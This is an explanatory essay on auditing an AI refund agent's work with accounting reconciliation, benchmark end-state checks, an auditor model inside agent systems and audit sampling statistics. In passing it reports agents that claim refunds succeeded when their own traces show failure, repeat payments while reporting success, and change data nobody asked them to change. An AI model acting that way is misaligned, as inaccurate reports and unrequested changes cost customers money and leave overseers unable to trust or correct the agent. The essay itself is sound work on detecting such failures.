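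Suppose a shop's books show $10,000 in its bank account, but the bank statement shows $10,470. The bookkeeper ticks off every entry that appears in both, which leaves two. The shop wrote a $500 cheque that a supplier hasn't cashed yet, and the bank took a $30 fee that the shop never entered. These two entries explain the whole difference, since $10,000 + $500 − $30 = $10,470. The cheque should clear, so the bookkeeper only has to look for it next month. The fee needs a new entry in the books.

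This works because the shop and the bank keep separate records, so a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the other. It doesn't catch mistakes that both records share. If the shop pays for ten kettles and only eight arrive, its books and the bank statement still agree about the payment.

Many companies do a *three-way match* before they pay a supplier, comparing the order, the invoice and the warehouse's receipt. Suppose a shop orders ten kettles at $50 each and the supplier invoices it for $500, but the warehouse receives only eight. The order and the invoice agree, and only the receipt shows that the shop owes $400.

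For a refund, the customer's order and the refund policy determine what the retailer owed, the ledger shows what it paid, and the agent's report is a claim, like a supplier's invoice. The agent's trace is mainly useful for explaining why these records disagree.

### The procedure for an agent

For the retailer's refunds, the auditor would work through these steps.

1. Extract each record independently. Reported refunds come from the agent's closing messages and ticket statuses, refund calls from the log, and payments from the payment company's own export.
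2. Match reports with payments on the shared key, such as refund number R901.
3. Match the rest on order number, amount and time.
4. Test in both directions, looking for a payment behind every report and a report behind every payment.
5. Use the trace to sort the unmatched items by type.
6. Wait until pending payments have settled, then match again.
7. Investigate whatever is left.

An auditor can easily spoil the first step by building the list of payments from only the refund numbers that appear in the agent's log. The list would then leave out any payment that nobody logged.

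To extract the reports, an auditor has to decide which of thousands of closing messages claim that a refund was issued. Simple text patterns may be good enough. Advani used them to separate claims of success from admissions of failure, and their results matched a human reader's judgments on 91.5% of 200 failed runs, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5.

The log usually contains more refund calls than the ledger has payments, because agents retry. In tests from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), business software rejected 31% of the changes attempted by a command-line agent, compared with 2% for an agent with ready-made tools. The auditor should group all attempts at the same refund before comparing them with the ledger.

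When matching reports to payments by amount and time, the auditor should accept a match only if exactly one report fits exactly one payment, and leave the rest for a person to review. Each report should also be matched to only one payment. If the agent pays twice for the same kettle, both payments fit the same report, and software that matches both to it will hide the duplicate.

### Reconciling the retailer's refunds

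Suppose that in one bad month the agent reports 8,000 refunds, but the payment company's records show only 7,540 completed refunds under the agent's credentials. The difference suggests that 460 customers are missing their money.

When the items are matched individually, 7,450 reports have a payment, 550 reports have no payment, and 90 payments have no report. The totals differ by only 460 because the 90 extra payments offset 90 of the missing ones.

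| Unmatched item | Number | What the trace shows | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund reported but never attempted | 350 | No refund call | Nothing |
| Refund reported after a rejected call | 120 | An error from the payment service | No payment |
| Refund reported, then failed at settlement | 80 | A call that the service accepted | A failed refund |
| Second payment of the same refund | 60 | Two calls, sometimes in separate runs | Two completed payments |
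| Payment on a task reported as refused | 30 | A refund call, then a refusal to the customer | A completed payment |

All 550 missing payments are false successes, but the agent's claim of success conflicts with its own trace in only 470 cases. In the other 80, "your refund is on its way" fairly described what the agent knew.

If refunds average $250, the retailer owes the 550 customers $137,500 and has paid $15,000 in duplicate refunds. If each error belongs to a different task, 640 of the month's 10,000 tasks went wrong, or 6.4%, far above the 1% that the managers might accept.

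An auditor who matched the records on the last day of the month would have found many more reports without a completed payment. Suppose 2,000 accepted refunds were still pending that day, and over the next five weeks 1,920 of them went through and 80 failed. With the 350 refunds the agent never attempted and the 120 that were rejected, the auditor's list would have had 2,470 entries. The auditor could have investigated the 470 unattempted and rejected refunds immediately, but could not have told from that day's records which pending refunds would fail.

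Grouping the unmatched items by date, tool version and error message is faster than investigating them one at a time. If 300 of the 350 refunds that the agent never attempted fall on one afternoon, perhaps the refund tool was unavailable and the agent carried on without it. That would be one fault to fix, but the 300 refunds would still have to be issued.

Rejected calls like the 120 seem to be a common source of failure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 507 simulated business tasks, including retail ones, and categorized the failures of 14 models. On average, about 80% of the failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Some agents continued as if the action had worked.

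Duplicates can have an innocent cause, such as a connection that drops during a payment and leaves the agent unable to tell whether the payment went through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied such cases. Leading models instructed to act exactly once repeated a change 0.5% of the time when an immediate check of the record could settle whether it had gone through. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way and a check couldn't settle the question.

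Agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so their reports are little help in finding duplicates. It works better to prevent duplicates with an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries the request out only once even if it arrives twice. Offering agents a key for every change cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

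The 30 payments on refused tasks need a different investigation because the customer may have deserved the refund, in which case only the message was wrong. In other cases the agent may have changed something nobody asked it to change, though this apparently doesn't happen often. When asked only for information, the command-line agent in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* changed data in 9 of 465 tasks, and the agent with ready-made tools did so in 2 of 466.

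### Matches that are still wrong

Some of the 7,450 matched refunds may still be wrong, because a match shows only that the agent made the payment it reported. If the agent refunds $800 for the $80 kettle and reports $800, the report and the ledger agree. If it looks up the wrong customer and refunds her order, the refund number in the log still matches the one in the ledger. The log and ledger entries come from the same tool call, so a mistake in the call ends up in both.

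Catching these errors requires the third record, of what the retailer owed. Software can compare all 7,450 payments with the original orders to check that each refund was no more than the price, went back to the card used for the purchase, and was for an order belonging to the customer who wrote in. It is harder to check whether a cracked lid justified a full or partial refund, because somebody has to read the message and apply the policy. That would take too long for every refund but is feasible for a sample.

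A refund that the retailer owed but the agent never attempted can be missing from both the agent's reports and the ledger. The agent reported no refund in 2,000 of its 10,000 tasks, but the ledger contains a payment for 30 of those. The reports and the ledger agree on the other 1,970, although some of those customers may have been owed money. Matching would find no discrepancies even if an agent ignored every customer.

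The original τ-bench had a similar problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because the correct outcome in the tasks it passed was an unchanged database. To find refunds that the agent wrongly withheld, the auditor has to start from accepted returns or from customers' messages.

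### How benchmarks compare end states

A benchmark can check amounts, payees and missing actions automatically, because its designers know how each task should end.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives a simulated customer instructions meant to allow only one correct result under the shop's policy. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her the most money. The correct result is a return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card, with no other change to the database.

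*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that the target database comes from a reference list of correct tool calls. The benchmark compares this target with the database the agent leaves behind. The agent may look up records in any order and word its messages freely, but the two databases must match. In the water bottle task, its messages must also contain two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, because the customer asked what she would save each way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass and still break the policy.

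Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept this database comparison and added telephone support tasks in which the customer can also act. The simulated customer has a phone with its own database, and the agent may have to explain how to turn off airplane mode. Success on these tasks depends on particular facts about the final state, such as whether the phone has service, rather than on a comparison of whole databases. The designers checked that each task's reference solution passed these tests and that it failed if any part was left out.

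AppWorld, the other benchmark on which Advani measured false success, also tests particular facts. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. People wrote each task's tests by hand. In one task, an agent has to request money from colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check that there is a request to each of the right people and that the agent didn't edit or delete older requests.

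Tests like these check only what their writers thought to include. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that some AppWorld tests accepted duplicate changes because the tests didn't count new records.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its software copies the database before and after the task and lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. The agent fails if it made any change the task didn't call for, except in fields the designers chose to ignore, such as timestamps. A duplicate record therefore causes a failure even if nobody wrote a test for duplicates.

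### What live systems lack

The retailer has no correct end state to compare with, because nobody has worked out in advance how 10,000 real tasks should end. Doing so takes a lot of effort even for a small benchmark. Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times, then checked those with low success rates for ambiguous instructions. Real customers also write messages that allow more than one answer.

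Each Agent-Diff run has its own isolated copy of the data, so the agent made every difference between "before" and "after". Other people and programs also write to a real retailer's database. While the agent is working, a customer may change her address, the warehouse may scan her return, and a supervisor may add a credit. Comparing her records before and after the task would show these changes mixed with the agent's.

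The retailer can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent its own login. The auditor can then list every change made under that login and apply Agent-Diff's rule by checking that a task called for each change. Code can also work out the correct amount for simple cases, such as an unopened item returned on time, but less standard cases still need a person.

*EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks while conditions change around them. It checks, among other things, whether the target record is right, whether the agent made the change exactly once, whether it left everything else alone and whether its final report is correct. In a small trial, the checker rejected all five records that the designers had corrupted and accepted all four valid ones. Nine cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the same checks would be suitable for auditing a refund in a busy database.

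### A separate auditor inside the agent system

An agent system can also check outcomes while it is still working. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a long task among three roles, each played by a language model. A manager chooses the next piece of work and sets the conditions for finishing it, an executor does the work, and an auditor inspects the result. The manager counts a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

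The auditor gets the executor's report but not the executor's reasoning or the record of how it worked. The auditor may use the report to find the right file or window, but must inspect that file or window directly to confirm the result. It may not change anything relevant to the task. If the software detects such a change, the audit can't count as evidence that the task was completed.

In one task, an executor had to save screenshots of two views of a data-processing tool. It saved a screenshot of the wrong view under the right filename. A check that the file existed would have passed, but the auditor looked at the image and noticed the mismatch. The manager then sent the work back.

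Ma and colleagues compared the system with ordinary agents that used the same model.

| Test | Model | Ordinary agent | With manager and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks using both the screen and the command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 long desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
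| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the same tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

These are large gains, but it isn't clear how much the auditor contributed to them. The system also adds a manager and gives the executor a fresh start in each round, and the researchers didn't test it with only the auditor removed. On OSWorld, their system could use the command line as well as the screen, while the ordinary agent had only the screen. The WeaveBench comparison is fairer because both versions ran on the same underlying agent software.

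The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the system's tokens (the units of text a model processes). In total, the system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

The auditor can also approve wrong results. If a user supplies new information and the system keeps relying on older evidence, the auditor may confirm an outdated state. If the manager misunderstands the task, the auditor checks the work against the wrong conditions. This may be why success on Terminal-Bench's data-science tasks fell from 79% to 67%, although the difference is only three runs out of 24.

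For the retailer, an auditor with read-only access to the ledger could catch the 350 refunds the agent never attempted and the 120 rejected ones within seconds, before the agent closed the ticket. It couldn't catch the 80 that failed later. Ordinary code could do the same lookup for much less money, so a model is probably worth paying for only when the check involves judgement, as with the screenshots.

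### Work that has no ledger

Some agents produce research reports or analyses, and no outside database records whether those are right. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to read a month of complaints and explain what is going wrong. The closest an auditor can come to reconciliation is to match each claim in the report with the evidence for it.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that helps a reviewer check an agent's report against the records of its work. The tool first copies the messages, tool calls and results from the agent's trace without interpreting them. A language model then groups these into pieces of work and adds labelled links between them, showing for example that a script produced a table, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim. The reviewer can start at a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the original records.

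In one example, an agent added a function to a software library, and the first version passed a test. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran a second test. It reported only one passing run in its final status, but the links between its claims and the evidence showed which test covered which behaviour. Reviewers should first check any claim with no supporting link, as they would a reported refund with no matching payment.

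The copied records are reliable, but the links are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be incomplete or wrong, and they haven't measured how often. A link may be missing because the claim has no support or because the model failed to find the support. The tool therefore lets readers open the original records with one click.

LEDGER traces how a claim came about, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the cited source supports it. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes automated checks, called probes, for this. NIST built a test system that writes research reports from a set of trusted documents. For every citation, a language model compares the claim with the source, gives a verdict under strict criteria and explains its verdict. The probes can run while the agent is working or after it has finished.

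Suppose the complaints report states that most broken kettles had faulty lids, and cites three tickets.

| NIST's criterion | Question | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the source support the claim? | One ticket is about a toaster |
| Completeness | Does the claim reflect the source's full message? | A customer also wrote that the courier had dropped the box |
| Sufficiency | Is the source strong enough for the claim? | Three tickets can't establish what happened to most kettles |

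NIST gives no accuracy figures for its probes, but Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) tested a similar method in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*. Their agent compared 2,335 claims with evidence and sent doubtful ones back to the author. The claims came from fact-checking collections with known answers. The agent correctly identified the relationship between claim and evidence 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem (89%), but also 295 of the 900 sound ones (33%).

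More than half of those claims were bad, and a decent report should have far fewer. If five of a report's 100 claims were bad, then at the same rates about four of the bad claims and 31 of the good ones would be sent back. Checking 35 claims by hand is still less work than checking 100, but one bad claim would probably get through.

The auditor should read the original tickets in the retailer's system rather than rely on the quotations in the agent's report, since an agent that misreads a ticket may also misquote it. It also makes sense to read a random sample of the month's complaints and check whether the report covers their subjects. If a fifth of the customers complained about late refunds and the report omits this, checking its citations won't reveal the omission.

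## How many tasks to sample

Software can match a month's 8,000 refunds with the ledger, so the auditor doesn't need a sample to find missing or duplicate payments. Sampling is for questions a person has to settle by reading, such as whether a cracked lid justified a full refund or whether the agent wrongly turned a customer away. At ten minutes each, reading all 10,000 tasks would take about 1,670 hours, while reading a sample of 299 would take about 50 hours.

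Reading fewer tasks creates *sampling risk*, which the PCAOB describes as the possibility that the auditor's conclusion differs from the one they would reach by applying the same check to every item. In an *incorrect acceptance*, the sample looks fine but the month's work wasn't good enough. In an *incorrect rejection*, the work was good enough but the sample happened to contain too many errors. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection mainly as a waste of effort, because the extra checks that follow ordinarily lead to the right answer. Nobody does extra checks after an incorrect acceptance, so auditors choose their sample sizes mainly to make it unlikely. (They can also misread a task they have sampled, and a bigger sample doesn't help with that.)

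### A sample with no errors

In *attribute sampling*, the auditor draws tasks at random, marks each one right or wrong, and uses the count to judge the error rate.

Suppose 1% of the agent's tasks are wrong. A task drawn at random is then right with probability 0.99, and a sample of n tasks contains no errors with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The auditor wants that probability to be at most 5%, so that an agent this bad would rarely produce a clean sample. For a tolerable error rate p, the sample size comes from

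(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

The answer is rounded up to a whole task.

| Tolerable error rate | Errors a month at that rate | Tasks to check, with no errors found | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.2% | 20 | 1,497 | 250 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 500 hours |

Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives nearly the same numbers.

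Financial auditors call this *discovery sampling* when they plan for no errors. The figure of 59 appears in *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The PCAOB's example uses 60 items, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which federal auditors follow, uses 58. These figures differ only because of rounding.

The same formula works for AI systems. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied it to eight sets of test prompts, most of them for finding harmful behaviour in language models. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to test for a harm rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, which is too few to test for a rate of 0.1%.

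An agent with an error rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample of 299 tasks at most one time in 20. This doesn't mean that after a clean sample there is a 95% chance that the agent's error rate is below 1%. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would produce a clean sample about 22% of the time, so the sample is much better at ruling out a terrible agent than at telling a mediocre one from a good one. By Kaur's calculation, it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds between a 1% rate and a 0.5% rate by a factor of ten. With 299, the factor is about 4.5.

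An auditor who wants more certainty can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing AI research agents, uses 0.01, which requires 459 clean trials for a 1% rate.

### Population size and rare disasters

A sample of 299 tasks is enough both for a retailer that handles 10,000 a month and for one that handles a million, because the chance of drawing a bad task depends on the share of tasks that are bad, which is 1% in both cases. The size of the list matters only because the auditor doesn't draw the same task twice, so each good task drawn very slightly raises the share of bad tasks among those left.

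| Tasks in the month | Tasks to check for a 1% rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 |

Both the AICPA and GAO treat any population above 5,000 as if it were infinite. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work for large operations but little for tiny ones. If an agent handles 50 tasks a month, a single error is a 2% error rate, and the auditor has to check 48 of the 50 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

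By the same arithmetic, a random sample will usually miss a rare, serious error. Suppose the agent emails one customer's address and order history to a stranger once in the month. A sample of 299 tasks has a 3% chance of including that one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 tasks. Even if the agent did this five times, a sample of 299 would miss all five about 86% of the time.

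Kaur reaches the same conclusion about harmful outputs from language models. If a model produces a harmful output once in every 10,000 trials, a test of 520 prompts will find none 95% of the time, and a test of 10,000 will still find none 37% of the time. For errors this rare and serious, the retailer needs a check that covers every task.

If a random sample turns up a disaster, the auditor shouldn't treat it as just one error out of 299. The count may still support a low error rate, but the retailer now knows that its agent can leak a customer's address.

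### A sample with errors

Suppose the auditor checks 150 tasks and finds two errors. The sample's error rate is 1.3%, which is the best single estimate of the rate for the whole month. The true rate could easily be higher, so the auditor also calculates an *upper error limit*, the highest error rate that is still consistent with the sample at the chosen confidence level.

For 95% confidence, the auditor divides a factor from a standard table by the sample size.

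| Errors found | Factor | Upper limit in a sample of 150 | Sample needed for an upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 3.2% | 475 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.2% | 630 |
| 3 | 7.76 | 5.2% | 776 |

The factors come from the Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare events occur by chance. Each factor is the average number of errors at which a sample this good would turn up only 5% of the time. If samples contain 4.75 errors on average, for example, a sample contains none with probability e^−4.75, or 0.9%, and exactly one with probability 4.75 × e^−4.75, or 4.1%. Together that makes 5%. (The factor for no errors gives 300 rather than 299 because the Poisson formula is a close approximation.)

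With two errors in 150 tasks, the auditor can report an error rate of 1.3% and an upper limit of 4.2%. The agent passes if the managers will accept up to 5%, but fails if they will accept at most 1%.

An auditor who allows no errors can keep the sample small but will often reject a good agent. If the agent's true error rate is 0.2%, well below the managers' 1% limit, a sample of 299 tasks will contain at least one error about 45% of the time. With a sample of 776, the auditor can allow three errors, and the same agent fails only about 7% of the time. The extra 477 tasks take about 80 hours to read, which may be justified if failing means switching the agent off.

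The closer the agent's error rate is to the limit, the more tasks it takes to show that the rate is under it. In the AICPA's table for a 5% tolerable error rate, the sample grows from 59 items when the auditor expects no errors to 181 at an expected rate of 2% and 361 at 3%. If the auditor expects a rate above the limit, there is little point in sampling to show that the agent is good enough.

GAO's manual handles all this with a short table for testing internal controls, such as whether a manager approved each payment.

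| Errors allowed | GAO: 5% tolerable rate, 90% confidence | Retailer: 1% tolerable rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 300 |
| 1 | 78 | 475 |
| 2 | 105 | 630 |
| 3 | 132 | 776 |

GAO's samples are much smaller, mostly because GAO allows a 5% error rate, which is too high for refunds. GAO accepts 90% confidence because its auditors usually have other evidence about the same controls. For tests of whether an agency obeyed the law, it suggests 32 items for 80% confidence if the agency's own checks work, and 58 items for 95% confidence if they don't. The retailer's auditor could likewise accept lower confidence on questions that the ledger match partly answers. There is usually no other evidence about whether the agent wrongly refused a refund, so 95% confidence makes more sense for that question.

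GAO tells auditors who enlarge a sample not to evaluate it with the same table. Doing so after a sample fails gives the agent another chance to pass. Suppose a sample of 299 tasks fails because of one error, and the auditor adds 176 tasks to reach 475, where one error is acceptable. For an agent with a 1% error rate, this raises the probability of passing from 5% to 7.5%. A third try would raise it further. Some sampling plans work in stages, but the auditor has to set the stages and the passing scores beforehand.

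### Splitting the refunds into groups

A random sample of the retailer's refunds will consist mostly of small ones, because most refunds are small. If the managers care about the amount of money refunded, the auditor should divide the refunds by size into groups, called *strata*, and sample each group separately. The PCAOB notes that this can reduce the total sample needed, because refunds within a group vary less than refunds overall.

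The auditor checks every refund in the top group. The retailer's month might look like this.

| Size of refund | Refunds | Total paid | Checked | Overpayments found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or more | 20 | $160,000 | All 20 | $300 | $300 |
| $500 to $4,999 | 980 | $1,040,000 | 98, worth $104,000 | $520 | $5,200 |
| Under $500 | 7,000 | $800,000 | 140, worth $16,000 | $80 | $4,000 |
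| Total | 8,000 | $2,000,000 | 258, worth $280,000 | $900 | $9,500 |

The auditor scales up each group's errors separately and then adds the results. In the middle group, the auditor checked a tenth of the money, so $520 of overpayments becomes $5,200. The $300 in the top group stays at $300 because the auditor checked every refund in that group. Treating all 258 refunds as one sample would give an estimate of about $6,400, which is too low because the sample contains far more than its share of large refunds.

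The $9,500 is only a best estimate. It rests on a handful of errors, so the upper limit would be a good deal higher.

The auditor may also want to check some refunds because they look suspicious. GAO allows this, but the results apply only to the refunds the auditor picked. If 10 of 30 suspicious refunds are wrong, that doesn't suggest that a third of all refunds are.

The auditor can also group tasks by kind, but separate conclusions about each kind require many more tasks. Supporting a 1% limit for each of five kinds takes five samples of 299 tasks with no errors, or 1,495 tasks in total. The auditor could instead spread one sample of 299 evenly over five equally common kinds. If all the tasks are right, the sample supports a limit of 1% overall and about 5% for each kind. Even this smaller sample would reveal a kind of task that the agent usually gets wrong.

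### Sampling dollars instead of refunds

*Monetary-unit sampling* gives every dollar, rather than every refund, the same chance of selection. The AICPA's guide, which calls it probability-proportional-to-size sampling, compares each dollar to a hook that snags the whole transaction it belongs to. Large refunds contain more dollars, so the auditor checks more of them without having to set up groups.

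Suppose the managers want to know whether overpayments come to more than $60,000 of the $2 million. The auditor takes these steps.

1. Divide the tolerable error by 3.00, the factor for no errors. This gives an interval of $20,000.
2. Divide the total by the interval. $2,000,000 ÷ $20,000 gives 100 selections.
3. Pick a random starting point between 1 and 20,000, say 7,300.
4. Go through the refunds keeping a running total, and select the ones that contain dollar number 7,300, dollar number 27,300, and so on.

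Near the first selection, the list might look like this.

| Refund | Running total | Selected? |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $7,230 | No |
| $400 | $7,630 | Yes, it contains dollar 7,300 |
| $35 | $7,665 | No |

An $80 refund has a 0.4% chance of selection, a $400 refund has 2%, and a $5,000 refund has 25%. The auditor is certain to select any refund of $20,000 or more.

If all 100 selections are correct, the upper limit on overpayments is 3.00 × $20,000, or $60,000, and the month passes. Suppose instead that the $400 refund should have been $300. The agent overpaid by $100, or 25% of the recorded amount. Since the refund represents a $20,000 interval, the auditor assumes that 25% of the interval was overpaid too.

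| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit with no errors | 3.00 × $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Projected overpayment | 25% × $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra allowance for sampling risk | $5,000 × 0.75 | $3,750 |
| Upper limit on overpayments | | $68,750 |

The 0.75 comes from the table of factors. Going from no errors to one raises the factor from 3.00 to 4.75, an increase of 1.75. The projected $5,000 accounts for 1.00 of that, and the extra allowance accounts for the remaining 0.75.

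The upper limit is above $60,000, so the test fails. The best estimate is that the agent overpaid by only $5,000, but the sample is too small to rule out $60,000. This plan fails if any selected refund below $20,000 is overpaid, even by a dollar, because the limit is $60,000 even when the auditor finds no overpayments.

The AICPA's method leaves room for some errors from the start. An auditor who expects about $5,000 of overpayments multiplies that by 1.6, subtracts the resulting $8,000 from $60,000, and divides the remaining $52,000 by 3. The interval falls to about $17,300 and the number of selections rises to 116, which means only 16 more refunds to check. If the auditor then found the same error, the upper limit would be about $59,600 and the month would just pass.

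GAO's current manual gives the same method for projecting errors as the 1983 guide, and says it works best when errors are few. GAO's auditors use this method when they expect errors in at most 10% of items, and prefer other methods when they expect errors in more than 30%.

The managers should consider carefully whether a $60,000 limit on losses is too high. Having a person approve every refund would cost roughly $5,000 a month. If the managers would accept a loss of only that much, the interval falls to $1,667 and the auditor needs 1,200 selections. A sample of 100 refunds is too small to show that the agent costs less than the approver, though it can rule out very large losses.

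### Refunds of zero

Monetary-unit sampling can't select a $0 refund, because the method samples dollars and the refund contains none. This matters a lot for agents. If an agent told a customer that her $80 was on its way and never paid it, the sample would miss the failure. Underpaid refunds are also hard to catch. If the agent paid $8 instead of $80, the refund has a tenth of the chance of selection it should have had.

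A sample drawn from payments therefore tests for overpayment. To test for underpayment, the auditor can apply the same method to the list of accepted returns, using the amount owed on each. The kettle is then listed at $80, and if the ledger shows no payment, the error is 100% of that amount.

When the agent refuses a refund, nobody records what the customer should have received, so the auditor can't use monetary-unit sampling for the 2,000 tasks on which the agent reported no refund. The auditor should instead draw an ordinary random sample of those tasks and read the customers' messages. If a sample of 299 contains only correct refusals, the auditor can put the rate of wrong refusals below 1%, or about 20 customers a month.

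### Errors that come in batches

An agent's mistakes often come in clusters because thousands of tasks share the same prompt, tools and model version, whereas human clerks make many of their mistakes one at a time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other shared causes of variation in agents' results, including retry rules, time limits and settings in the services that agents call.

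Suppose the refund tool fails one afternoon and the agent wrongly reports 300 refunds as paid. If the auditor draws 299 tasks at random from the month's 10,000, about nine of them will be errors, and the chance of missing all 300 errors is about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the auditor groups the tasks into batches of 20 in the order they arrived, because batches are easier to review, and draws 15 batches at random. The sample is nearly the same size, at 300 tasks, but the errors fill only 15 of the month's 500 batches, so the auditor has a 63% chance of missing every one.

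The usual correction is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. With m tasks in a batch and a correlation of ρ between tasks in the same batch, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between batches, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It is 0 if batches differ no more than they would by chance, and 1 if each batch is entirely right or entirely wrong. With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the auditor needs about 870 tasks instead of 299.

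A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. Researchers have measured it for repeated runs of the same prompt or task.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Design effect for batches of 20 | Tasks to check for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 0 | 1 | 299 |
| Example above | 0.1 | 2.9 | about 870 |
| Khurdi, harmful database changes | 0.21 | 5.0 | about 1,500 |
| *Who Gets Named*, people named in answers | 0.26 | 5.9 | about 1,760 |
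| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, task scores | 0.78 | 15.8 | about 4,730 |

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), language models answered 120 prompts 20 times each, but the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as about 407 independent ones. The correlation of 0.78 in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes from a Claude Sonnet agent that attempted each task five times.

These numbers are probably too high for an ordinary batch of refunds, because the 20 customers write different messages. They could be too low for a batch that falls during an outage. The retailer has to estimate its own correlation, which is hard. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research on medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely.

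The design effect is also a shortcut. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each batch have its own error rate. For batches of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, that model requires 28 clean batches, or 560 tasks, so the shortcut's estimate of 870 tasks is conservative here.

The simplest solution is for the auditor to draw individual tasks at random from the whole month instead of sampling in batches. A sample of 299 is then enough for that month, however the errors cluster.

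Predicting the next month is harder. If the refund tool tends to fail on one afternoon every quarter, two months in three will look fine. A new model version causes a similar problem. If the retailer switches versions mid-month, only about 150 of the 299 tasks come from the new one, and 150 clean tasks support an upper limit of 2% rather than 1%. Sampling more tasks from the same few versions or prompts does little to predict how a new one will behave. *How Many Sources* warns that the usual formulas also understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters.

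Checking one task of each kind can miss harmful errors, even if errors cluster by kind of task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models repeatedly on 20 tasks in simulated company databases, using ordinary code to compare the database before and after each run and look for harmful changes. No model caused harm on every run of any task. In the main development set, even the combinations of model and task that produced harm had clean runs 80% of the time. The most capable model caused harm in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

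Because Khurdi designed the tasks so that harm would be neither very rare nor certain, these rates don't carry over to refunds. But they are a good reason not to assume a whole kind of task was done correctly because one example was.

Because of clustering, auditors should also state what they counted. Kaur describes a safety test of Anthropic's older Claude 2 model that used 328 prompts and reported four harmful cases. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but counted the harmful cases by prompt. Readers therefore can't work out from the published numbers how often a single response was harmful, which is the rate that matters to a user. Similarly, a retailer that reports "four errors" should say whether it counted tasks, customers or afternoons with errors.

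When an error does come from an outage, the managers may want to leave it out as a one-off. GAO allows this only if the auditor has highly persuasive evidence that the error isn't representative, confirms through testing that the same kind of error doesn't occur elsewhere, and gets the audit director's approval. Even then, the auditor must evaluate the error separately. For the retailer, this would mean checking every refund from that afternoon and adding the actual errors to the estimate for the rest of the month.

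### Tasks with missing evidence

Some sampled tasks will have no trace, or a trace too incomplete to judge. Replacing them with tasks that are easier to check is a mistake because it removes the worst-documented work from the audit.

When evidence for a sampled task is missing, both GAO and the PCAOB tell auditors to count the task as an error unless they can find other evidence for it. In a small sample, even a few of these tasks can change the conclusion. If 297 of 299 tasks are right and two have no evidence, counting those two as errors raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.0% to 2.1%, and an agent that might have passed at a 1% threshold fails.

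Other evidence can answer some questions about a task but not others. If the trace for the kettle refund is missing, the payment company's record can still show that $80 reached the right card, but not that the agent checked the customer's identity first. The task may therefore count as correct in a test of whether the retailer paid and as an error in a test of whether the agent checked identity.

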